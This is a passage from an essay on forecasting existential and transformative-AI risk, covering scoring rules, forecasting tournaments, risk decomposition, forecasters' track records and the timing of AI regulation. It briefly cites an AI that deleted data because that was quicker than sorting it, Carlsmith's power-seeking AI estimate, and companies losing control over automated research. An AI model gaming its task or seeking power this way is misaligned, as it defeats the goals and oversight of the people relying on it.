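Agreement on an estimate would not prove it right. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers a question from a survey of AI researchers. The researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%, but nine-tenths of the models' answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. The models learned from much of the same writing, so they may only be repeating a commonly quoted figure.

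### Would anyone notice an exaggerated forecast?

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, another puts it at 1 in a million, and the first has a better record on ordinary questions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that record is no reason to prefer the first forecaster's estimate, because it hardly shows whether someone exaggerates rare risks.

They support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always knows and reports the true probability. G also knows it but never reports a figure below 1%. F is better by design, and they ask how many forecasts it takes for F to have a 95% chance of scoring higher.

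The answer depends on the scoring rule. The log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. If you give rain a 90% chance, you score −0.11 when it rains and −2.3 when it stays dry, and a score closer to zero is better. For this rule, the argument goes:

1. F and G give different answers to only 1 question in 100.
2. On those questions, G's expected score is worse by about 0.01 at most, so the average gap over all questions is roughly 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.
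3. Luck also affects the scores. Over N questions, it typically moves a forecaster's average by about √(0.1/N).
4. For luck to be smaller than the gap, N must be around 1/0.01⁴, or 100 million.

The number is about a trillion with the Brier score, which is based on squared errors. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare risks.

Their estimate ignores constants, and including them raises the first figure to about 2 billion. But it also assumes that F and G answer different questions. Most of the luck comes from this, because G might simply get an easier set. Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions, and the luck that affects both forecasters then cancels out. Narayanan and Kapoor do not calculate this case, but it is quite simple:

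1. F and G get identical scores except on questions with a true probability below 1%, so only those matter.
2. On each of those, F's expected lead is about 0.0025.
3. G gains ground whenever one of the unlikely events happens. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.05 per question.
4. After n such questions, F's expected lead is 0.0025n, and luck typically moves it by 0.05√n.
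5. For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the expected lead must be about 1.645 times as large as the typical effect of luck. This gives √n = 1.645 × 0.05/0.0025, so n is about 1,100.

In the original mix, only 1 question in 100 has a probability this low, so F and G would need about 110,000 questions. Chance variation in the result is skewed because a few rare events have a big effect on it, and allowing for this raises both figures by up to a third.

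| How the forecasters compete | Forecasts needed from each |
|---|---|
| Different questions, ignoring constants | 100 million |
| Different questions, including constants | 2 billion |
| The same questions, with all probabilities equally common | 110,000 to 140,000 |
| The same questions, all with a true probability below 1% | 1,100 to 1,400 |

Someone who exaggerated seriously would be even easier to catch than G, because most of G's mistakes are small. When the true probability is below 1%, it averages 0.5%, so G is often wrong only by a factor of two. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is 1 in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so people would have good reason to suspect the forecaster.

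Exaggeration about rare events is therefore detectable in principle. Statisticians are also developing better ways to check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proposes a method for extreme events. But these methods can't check forecasts of extinction, because there is no large set of comparable extinctions to test them against. A forecaster who is good at predicting floods and military coups may also be bad at predicting superintelligence.

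Forecasts of early arrival are easier to check, because the probabilities are higher and AI passes many smaller milestones along the way. If a forecaster gives each of 29 unrelated milestones a 10% chance, and those probabilities are right, the chance that none happens is below 5%. But AI milestones are related, and a single breakthrough might bring ten at once, so a forecaster's record over a few years may be weak evidence of skill.

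Some forecasts of AI milestones can also be checked within months. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answers from experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 4 hours. Anyone can check in January 2027 whether any of these forecasts was right.

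Records on longer forecasts are rare. *Long range subjective probability* evaluated forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about changes in national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, some of which nobody could score until 2022. Specialists beat non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Both subjects had plenty of precedents, so the results are encouraging for forecasts of gradual change but provide little evidence about forecasts of the first superintelligence.

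Accuracy on short-term forecasts has not yet helped anyone choose between the two sides on extinction risk. By 2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought long-term catastrophes were.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the log score encourages exaggeration, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. An unsure forecaster would therefore do best to report the higher end of the plausible range. This distorts the forecast less than it sounds, because if you think a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 1 in a million, the overall chance is just over 0.5%, which is far closer to the higher figure. A government comparing costs and benefits should use that 0.5%.

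### Taleb and Tetlock on rare events

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research introduced superforecasters, also doubts that their skill extends to very rare events. *False Dichotomy Alert*, which he wrote with Lu and Mellers, replies to Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who wrote *The Black Swan*. Taleb and two co-authors had called the use of forecasting tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade".

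Tetlock and colleagues replied that they had never designed the tournaments for that. They wanted to help American intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have an answer, and they chose events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening. They expect their methods' benefits to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and they admit that nobody knows where the methods stop being useful.

Ord's estimates of the chance of advanced AI, roughly 10% by 2029 and 20% by 2031, fall within the range of probabilities that superforecasters have practised on. Their 0.38% estimate for extinction is far outside it. But most of the practice questions resolved within about a year, so a good record on them is only modest evidence that forecasts about AI in 2031 will be accurate.

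Taleb would instead take precautions against dangers that could spread through a whole system, such as pandemics, without relying on forecasts. But he accepts that some warnings are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues argue that separating these from serious warnings requires judging their probability, even if nobody writes the judgement down. Without that judgement, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto a technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

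Better forecasts reduce how many false alarms a government has to tolerate. In an illustration based on their earlier results, Tetlock and colleagues show that a government using superforecasters could catch half of all real threats while raising false alarms for 16% of harmless cases. With ordinary forecasters, catching the same share of threats would mean false alarms for 31%. To catch 84% of real threats, even a government using superforecasters would have to accept false alarms for half of the harmless cases. Forecasters can describe this trade-off, but politicians have to decide how many false alarms to accept.

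Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered that the probability of a disaster says little about its size. If K is the smallest loss that counts as a disaster, then:

Expected loss from disasters = K × P(loss > K) + ∫ P(loss > x) dx, for all x above K

The first term is the expected damage if every disaster were only just big enough to count. The second adds the extra damage from bigger ones, and can be much larger. If there is a 1% chance of a war that kills at least a million people, the first term is 10,000 deaths. If the chance of a war killing at least a given number of people falls with the cube of that number, the second term adds only 5,000. If it falls with that number to the power of 1.1, the tail is much fatter and the second term adds 100,000. Two governments could agree on the 1% and still disagree by a factor of about seven on the expected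 number of deaths.

A forecast of an AI "catastrophe" has a serious problem if the forecaster doesn't specify how big the catastrophe would be. This matters less for extinction, which by definition means that everyone dies. Forecasts of when AI will arrive have a similar gap. A government that knows there is a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2029 still knows almost nothing about how much good or harm it would do.

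Taleb and colleagues also asked whether any military decision would change if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%. Perhaps none would, but larger changes can matter. Tetlock and colleagues had asked what a prudent president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. An increase that large could easily justify buying masks and ventilators. Forecasts of AI are too rough to distinguish 15% from 17%, but a government may only need to know whether the chance is closer to 1% or 10%.

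### Breaking the risk into parts

Tokson, the law professor who recommended maximin for AI, thinks experts can estimate the risk of extinction by dividing it into parts. To estimate whether AI will surpass people overall, they can look at the fields where it already has, at past breakthroughs, and at how other rapidly improving technologies developed. To estimate whether it would pursue the wrong goals, they can look at AI systems that have already done so. One of Tokson's examples was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted the data because that was quicker. To estimate whether people would survive, Tokson looks at what humans have done to less capable species, which now go extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

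These precedents answer the claim that history offers no evidence, but they help much less in estimating a probability. An AI that deletes a file shows that goals can go wrong, but not whether the chance of a disastrous failure in a superintelligence is 1% or 50%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divided the risk into four components and found no expert estimates for any of them, so it had to use rough guesses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that it is still unclear whether superforecasters can estimate something as specific as how much a given AI ability would help with one step of a cyberattack.

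Multiplying also makes errors bigger. Joe Carlsmith's draft report on power-seeking AI, a well-known example of this method, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from six steps:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

If each of these numbers were a third lower, the result would be 0.45%, close to the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100. So two people with similar views about every step could reach estimates that differ by a factor of 11.

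The method can also make a risk look too small. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, as titotal recounts. Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than people thought, and so more likely to survive the later ones. If Trump's chance at each stage had been 80%, his overall chance would have been 26%.

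Tokson's method works better for arrival dates. Researchers can measure how quickly computing power is growing, how much more efficient algorithms are becoming, and how long a task AI can complete. They can check and correct their estimates every few months. The hardest part is deciding how much of this progress is needed for transformative AI, which still requires judgement. But an arrival forecast doesn't require guesses about whether a future AI would seek power, whether it could get it, and whether anyone would survive, the steps with the least evidence.

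Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive also have a clearer baseline than forecasts of extinction. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers noted that astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect one. Estimates of extinction risk from AI have no equivalent baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. Two forecasters who give different chances of extinction may just be assuming different amounts of safety work. Forecasters of arrival can state their assumption, as the AI Futures Project does in assuming that no government slows development.

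### Probabilities that nobody states

Molly Hickman, who worked on the 2022 tournament and later joined Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who refuse to give a probability still rely on one. She argued that they describe the risk in phrases such as "negligible" or "not urgent", which readers interpret differently, and that when they say restricting AI would increase the risk, they should be able to say by how much.

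A policy decision can imply an estimate of the risk even when nobody has made one explicitly. In the earlier example, a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, so a $1 billion rule is worth having if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. If a minister accepts those figures but rejects the rule, the decision implies that the rule would lower the chance by less than that, unless the minister has another reason for refusing, such as concern for the people who would bear the cost.

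Writing down numbers also exposes mistakes. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in a million and the chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack on the power grid at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to 1 in 1,000. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of reaching 1 in 1,000 is already a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. If the sceptic had called the risk "tiny" before the attack and "worrying" after it, nobody would have noticed the inconsistency.

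Some evidence suggests that numbers improve forecasts too. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which works on early warning of mass killings, has highlighted research in which rounding people's numerical forecasts to match categories such as "very unlikely" made them significantly less accurate. This supports using numbers where forecasters have some skill. Where they have none, "0.38%" may only give false precision to a guess more honestly described as "very unlikely".

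Hickman is therefore right that governments can't avoid judging the risk of extinction, but the argument gives them no way to tell a good judgement from a bad one. It is more useful for forecasting when advanced AI will arrive, because governments can watch the forecast change as evidence comes in. Hickman's example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February, so an official following the forecast would have had nearly two weeks of clear warning.

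### How rough can an estimate be?

A government does not need an exact estimate to make a decision. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, for example, calls for precautions if there is "even a 1% chance" that technology people might not survive will arrive within a decade. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% and someone who thinks it is 20% can both accept that argument.

The earlier worked example shows which estimates matter most. In it, a rule that removed 5% of the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe was worth $25 billion. Here is what happens if one probability changes at a time:

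| Chance of early arrival | Chance of catastrophe after arrival | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10% | $45 billion |
| 5% | 10% | $25 billion |
| 1% | 10% | $5 billion |
| 5% | 1% | $2.5 billion |
| 5% | 0.1% | $250 million |

In the tournament, experts estimated a 9% chance of AGI by 2030, and superforecasters estimated 1%. If the rule costs $1 billion, it is worth having on either estimate, so a legislature could pass it without deciding which group to believe. But the rule is not worth that cost if the chance of catastrophe after AGI arrives is only 0.1%, and the evidence is too weak to rule that out.

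Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against expensive rules whose only purpose is to prevent extinction than against cheap preparations for early arrival. If the rule cost $20 billion and the chance of catastrophe were fixed at 10%, it would pass a cost-benefit test using the experts' estimate of arrival but fail using the superforecasters', so a legislature would have to decide whose forecasts to trust.

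## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

A legislature choosing between forecasters can check how their earlier forecasts turned out. In tournaments and surveys with precise questions, forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Some company executives have predicted progress that never came. If people exaggerate the chance of early advanced AI, as critics say, that error should be common among forecasters.

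Forecasters were already underestimating AI progress before ChatGPT. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) tracks forecasts of AI scores on MATH, a set of math contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The first year's scores were at the far upper end of what the forecasters had thought possible. Experts who had made only informal guesses had also expected lower scores.

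### The 2022 tournament, three years on

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had answers, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On four tests of AI, both groups of forecasters had given low probabilities to what happened:

| Test | What AI had to do | Superforecasters | Experts |
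|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Reach gold-medal level by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single surprise of this kind would mean little. If the four results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the results were closely related, because the same advances in language models raised scores on all the tests. If all four depended entirely on whether AI progress was fast, the chance could have been as high as 2.3% by the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% by the experts'. The superforecasters were probably too pessimistic about AI progress, but four related results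 aren't enough to tell by how much.

The experts came closer than superforecasters on AI, though perhaps only because specialists tend to be hopeful about their own field. On climate technology, both groups overestimated progress instead of underestimating it, and the experts made larger errors, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the true figure was 10,000. When the institute compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own field, the two groups were almost equally accurate overall.

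Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did no better than extending the trend. This is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Assuming no change works well for those questions, but it would have been very inaccurate for the AI tests.

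The low probabilities were therefore too low for AI progress but looked reasonable on many other subjects. This is some reason to raise estimates of how likely advanced AI is to arrive early, but not of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe after it arrives, since none of the 38 answers concerned that. A legislature also cannot settle the question of catastrophe by listening to the most accurate participants, because their views on extinction were much the same as everyone else's.

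### Forecasts made since 2025

The institute now surveys a panel of experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, which drew on 339 experts. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert put the chance at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

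AI helped solve two of them in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow, as Quanta Magazine reported. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof was about 17 million lines of code and that two organisations that maintain the proof-checking software and its library endorsed it the next day.

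The 60% forecast holds up well, because the event happened. The 10% forecast looks too low, since both proofs came more than a year before its deadline. But these forecasts are medians, and the experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter of them put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

The question is harder to score than the headlines suggest because it requires a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that someone has found a solution. If people did some of the work, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. The specialists could disagree, because Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. As for the Navier-Stokes result, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports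 that a mathematician questioned whether OpenAI had followed directions from his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denied that it had.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but defended the institute's slow process for evaluating solutions. The survey question may therefore remain unresolved for some time. Governments mainly want to know what AI can do, and for that the proofs matter more than the institute's formal evaluation.

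Forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems from the research group Epoch AI, were also too low. The problems in its first three tiers resemble those a doctoral student might spend several days on. The median expert on the panel expected the best AI to solve 55% of them by the end of 2027. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

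Scores on the harder fourth tier rose even faster. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro then solved 13% in a single run. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). Traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* had at one point put only a 4% chance on any system reaching 90% by the end of 2026. They thought a score between 60% and 70% was most likely.

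OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems in its fourth tier, along with their solutions. That access can't explain GPT-5.4 Pro's score, because the model solved 55% of the problems OpenAI couldn't access and 25% of those it could.

Epoch also released a revised version of the test in June 2026, with 43 problems in the fourth tier, according to systems-analysis.ru. The scores from 2025 and September 2026 are therefore not strictly comparable, but the effect is probably small. If Epoch had simply dropped five problems that GPT-5.4 Pro failed to solve, that model's score would have risen from 38% to 42%, still far below 97.6%.

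The panellists' written explanations show where some of them went wrong. One thought the fastest progress was already over. A mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at advanced mathematics, arguing that it takes creativity they could not get from patterns in text. Several who thought a Millennium Prize solution unlikely noted that AI could solve less than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's fourth tier. That was true at the time, but within about a year it was a poor guide to what AI could do.

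In spring 2026, the panel expected AI to reliably complete software tasks of 3 to 4 hours by the end of the year, and AI reached that range before the survey closed. When the survey opened on 20 April, AI could reliably complete tasks of an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Predictions that came too early

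Critics can also point to many forecasts that were too optimistic, especially from people with something to sell. In 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Murphy and colleagues estimate that driverless cars from all companies provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. One of their panellists put the fleet of Waymo, the market leader, at 1,500 cars in 2025.

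Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later this was not true of the software industry as a whole, although Amodei said it was true of many teams at Anthropic. An executive who sees a new tool working well inside an AI company may underestimate how long other companies will take to adopt it.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came much closer. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, later identified as Navier-Stokes, and would do so within "a year or year and a half". That period ended in July 2026, and OpenAI announced its solution two months later, so Hassabis named the wrong company but was nearly right about when AI would solve the problem. The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute was much further off in June 2025, when he said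 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

Murphy and colleagues note that prominent leaders of AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI at dates from 2026 to 2029. Most of those dates have not arrived. When an executive names a date without a probability, the prediction is of little use to a government. If the date passes, people can call the prediction a failure, but they can't tell whether the executive was 90% or 30% sure. The panel was much more cautious, giving an average 23% chance that the world in 2030 would look most like a scenario in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields.

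A missed date is strong evidence against a confident prediction but only weak evidence against a modest one. Suppose a forecaster gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving in each of the three-year periods that began in 2017, 2020 and 2023. By that forecast, the chance of it not arriving in any of them was 0.9³, or 73%, so the forecaster should have expected not to see it by the end of 2025. If the forecaster had given each period a 50% chance, the chance of it not arriving would have been only 12.5%. The early-arrival argument usually relies on probabilities closer to 10% than to 50%, so a few years without transformative AI are little evidence that those probabilities are too high.

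In 2025, the *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later, by about two years in Daniel Kokotajlo's case, which made the year in the title look too early. In 2026, they and several other well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier. They were all reacting to much the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

Moving a forecast back and forth like this is not a sign of bias. A forecaster who knew that the next revision would be to a later date should already have made it. Postponing the date by a year every year would be more suspicious, because it would suggest that the forecasters never learned from being too early.

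But the size of the revisions shows how imprecise the median is. An official who had based the deadline for new safety rules on Kokotajlo's median would have postponed it in 2025 and then had to rush in 2026. Planning for his whole range of dates would have been safer. Forecasters known for predicting early dates can also underestimate progress. *AI 2027*, for example, did not predict the speed-up of autumn 2026.

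### From test scores to transformative AI

Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people wondered whether the Riemann proof was the beginning of advanced superintelligence. But a system can be brilliant at mathematics without being able to transform the economy, and mathematics suits current AI unusually well. One of the institute's panellists pointed out that a computer can check whether an answer is right, so developers can reward a model for correct answers millions of times during training.

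Most jobs don't offer such quick and reliable feedback. A manager may wait years to learn whether a decision was good, and a robot that practises on real plumbing can flood a house. The panellists agreed more about the limits of robotics than about any other obstacle. One roboticist expected problems with sensors and communication delays to slow progress "regardless of how good the brain is". Musk's robotaxi forecast is a useful warning, because driverless cars could handle many ordinary roads years before they carried a noticeable share of passengers.

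AI research may be more like mathematics than plumbing, because much of it consists of writing code and running experiments on computers, where a model can quickly test an idea. If so, the forecasts that underestimated AI progress matter more to people who fear that AI will speed up its own development than to people who want to know when it will replace most workers.

Few recent forecasts about the wider economy can be checked yet. The panel's median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Its median forecast for white-collar employment was 2% growth between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. A quarter of the experts expected white-collar employment to fall by more than 4%. The panel's forecasts about jobs can't be checked until the end of 2027 at the earliest,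 so nobody knows yet whether these forecasts are as far off as the ones about mathematics.

The panel has so far treated AI's progress on tests as weak evidence of a transformation. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale from 5 (comparable to a leading brand of windscreen wipers) to 10 (comparable to the rise of humans). Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose by only 0.2, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39. These small changes may be sensible, since AI can do well on tests without changing society much, but they may also repeat the mistake that forecasters made in 2022. The panellists gave these answers before AI solved either of the Millennium Prize Problems.

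Accuracy over three years is also a poor guide to accuracy over ten. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. Accuracy fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage over other forecasters to begin with. Specialists had no clear advantage over superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. If technology follows the same pattern, forecasts for the 2030s therefore deserve much less trust than forecasts for next year.

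This unreliability supports Ord's advice to spread the probability widely across arrival dates. For someone whose median is 2045, a wider spread raises the probability of arrival before 2030, although critics sometimes treat the unreliability as a reason to dismiss early dates.

The forecasting record can help a legislature decide on the $20 billion rule, which passed a cost-benefit test using the experts' 9% chance of AGI by 2030 but failed using the superforecasters' 1%. With the other figures unchanged, the rule breaks even at 4%. A weighted average of the two forecasts reaches 4% if the experts get at least three-eighths of the weight. That much weight is easy to defend, because the experts were closer on all four AI tests. A probability above 9% would be harder to defend if the only evidence for it were four related tests and some remarkable results in mathematics.

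## Is it safer to wait for evidence or to prepare rules in advance?

Even a legislature that accepts the experts' 9% chance that advanced AI will arrive early may do better to wait. If it could pass an equally good law once the danger became clear, acting now would only add expense. That chance is a reason to act now only if acting later would probably fail.

### The value of waiting

The comparison between acting now and acting later is:

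Gain from acting now = P(early arrival) × P(a later response comes too late) × loss avoided − extra cost of acting now

The loss avoided is what a timely rule would save if AI arrived early. In the earlier example, early AI had a 10% chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe and the rule removed 5% of that risk, so the loss avoided is $500 billion. Suppose the rule costs $2 billion a year, and the alternative is to adopt it in five years if it still looks necessary. Acting now then costs an extra $10 billion. The table shows the gain or loss from acting now.

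| Chance of early arrival | A later response has a 20% chance of coming too late | A later response has an 80% chance of coming too late |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$9 billion | −$6 billion |
| 5% | −$5 billion | +$10 billion |
| 9% | −$1 billion | +$26 billion |

If a later response would probably work, waiting is better on all three forecasts. If it would probably fail, acting now is better unless the chance of early arrival is as low as 1%. Two people who agree about when advanced AI will arrive can therefore disagree about whether to regulate now, because only one of them trusts governments to react in time.

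Waiting also gives lawmakers time to learn what they should regulate. Leicht's *A Moving Target* describes how the technology kept changing while the EU wrote its AI Act. The drafters began with AI systems built for a particular use and added a section on general-purpose models late in the process. Companies then started making models more capable by giving them longer to work on each problem, which the new section did not account for. Some of the old design is still in the law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act defines a "serious incident" in terms of AI systems only, although the rules for models rely on the same definition.

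Mistakes like these reduce the gain from acting now. One case in the table has a 5% chance of early arrival and an 80% chance that a later response comes too late. If a rule written today has a 50% chance of missing the dangerous models altogether, its expected benefit in that case falls from $20 billion to $10 billion, and the gain disappears.

### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, during the 2024 dispute over California's SB 1047, that waiting was fairly safe. The bill's supporters said that if California waited for dangerous models to appear, it would act too late. Ball replied that this makes sense only to someone who believes all of the following:

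1. Models will jump from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, such as $500 million in damage.
2. Nobody will keep those models under control. A developer might release one openly from the start, a company might guard a closed one badly, open-source developers might soon match it, or a malicious group might build its own.
3. Governments will remain indifferent while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

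Ball found a sudden jump the most plausible of these. The damage from a cyberattack depends on the size of the target as well as the attacker's skill, so a modest improvement in a model's hacking ability might allow a great deal of harm. He thought it unlikely that dangerous models would escape control, because companies can monitor how customers use a closed model and would have to be fanatical to release a dangerous one openly. He rejected the idea that the government would be indifferent. During the pandemic, the federal government had taken sweeping control of the economy within weeks. It could also seize every frontier developer's computers, and "even the office furniture", under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

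Ball's list is in effect a way to estimate the formula's middle term, the chance of acting too late. Someone who gave the three beliefs probabilities of 50%, 20% and 20% would put that chance at 2%. To reach 80%, they would need to be about 93% sure of each belief.

But a government that worries a great deal about the risk may still fail to agree on a law in time, or may act quickly and do the wrong thing. If the chance of either failure is 80%, the overall probability rises from 2% to 8%. A company can also cause harm with a model it has never released, for example by using it to automate research that the company can't supervise properly. If this raises the chance of losing control from 20% to 50%, the overall probability rises again, from 8% to 20%. These failures don't require a sudden jump in AI progress, since gradual progress can overtake a legislature that takes five years to pass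 a law.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Ball's beliefs about the technology have held up reasonably well. In a June 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said models with "scary cyber capabilities" had arrived about when he expected, in late 2025 or early 2026. Anthropic said its Mythos model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and initially limited access to the model. The danger therefore appeared first in a closed model whose developer was being careful, as Ball had predicted.

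But that outcome depended on the developer. Winter and Bullock point out that a company could probably have legally released an equally capable model to the public without warning. Ball had also wrongly predicted that DeepSeek, an open-source developer, would stop releasing its best model openly by the end of March 2026. He still expected it to stop eventually, but said the Chinese state seemed more worried about jobs than about catastrophic risks.

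Governments responded, but the American response was quick in some ways and stalled in others. In spring 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House had no specific legal power to block the model and no stated threshold for doing so. The article quotes Ball calling the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

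On 12 June, the US government intervened much more forcefully. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5, inside or outside the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. It believed officials were reacting to a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, but said the government's letter gave no details and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but Ball, who had worked for the administration and was about to join Anthropic's rival OpenAI, also criticised officials for imposing the controls with about 90 minutes' notice.

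The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Congress moved much more slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a bill senators were negotiating that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. But President Trump still opposed regulation, Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

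Ball was therefore right that a frightened government can act within hours. But he had also predicted that waiting would produce a better law, based on evidence and aimed at the most likely risks. Two years later, there was evidence about cyberattacks but still no such federal law. The president instead used an export-control power that restricted access by nationality, so it applied to a French engineer in Anthropic's own office but not to an American hacker.

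A quick order is enough for some dangers. Even a clumsy response will be in time if officials can switch off a model before anybody misuses it. An order would help little if somebody had already stolen the model, or if nobody in government could tell whether it was safe. The middle term of the formula is therefore probably low for a closed model with a visible danger, and much higher for a danger that develops unseen inside a company.

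### Ball's later views

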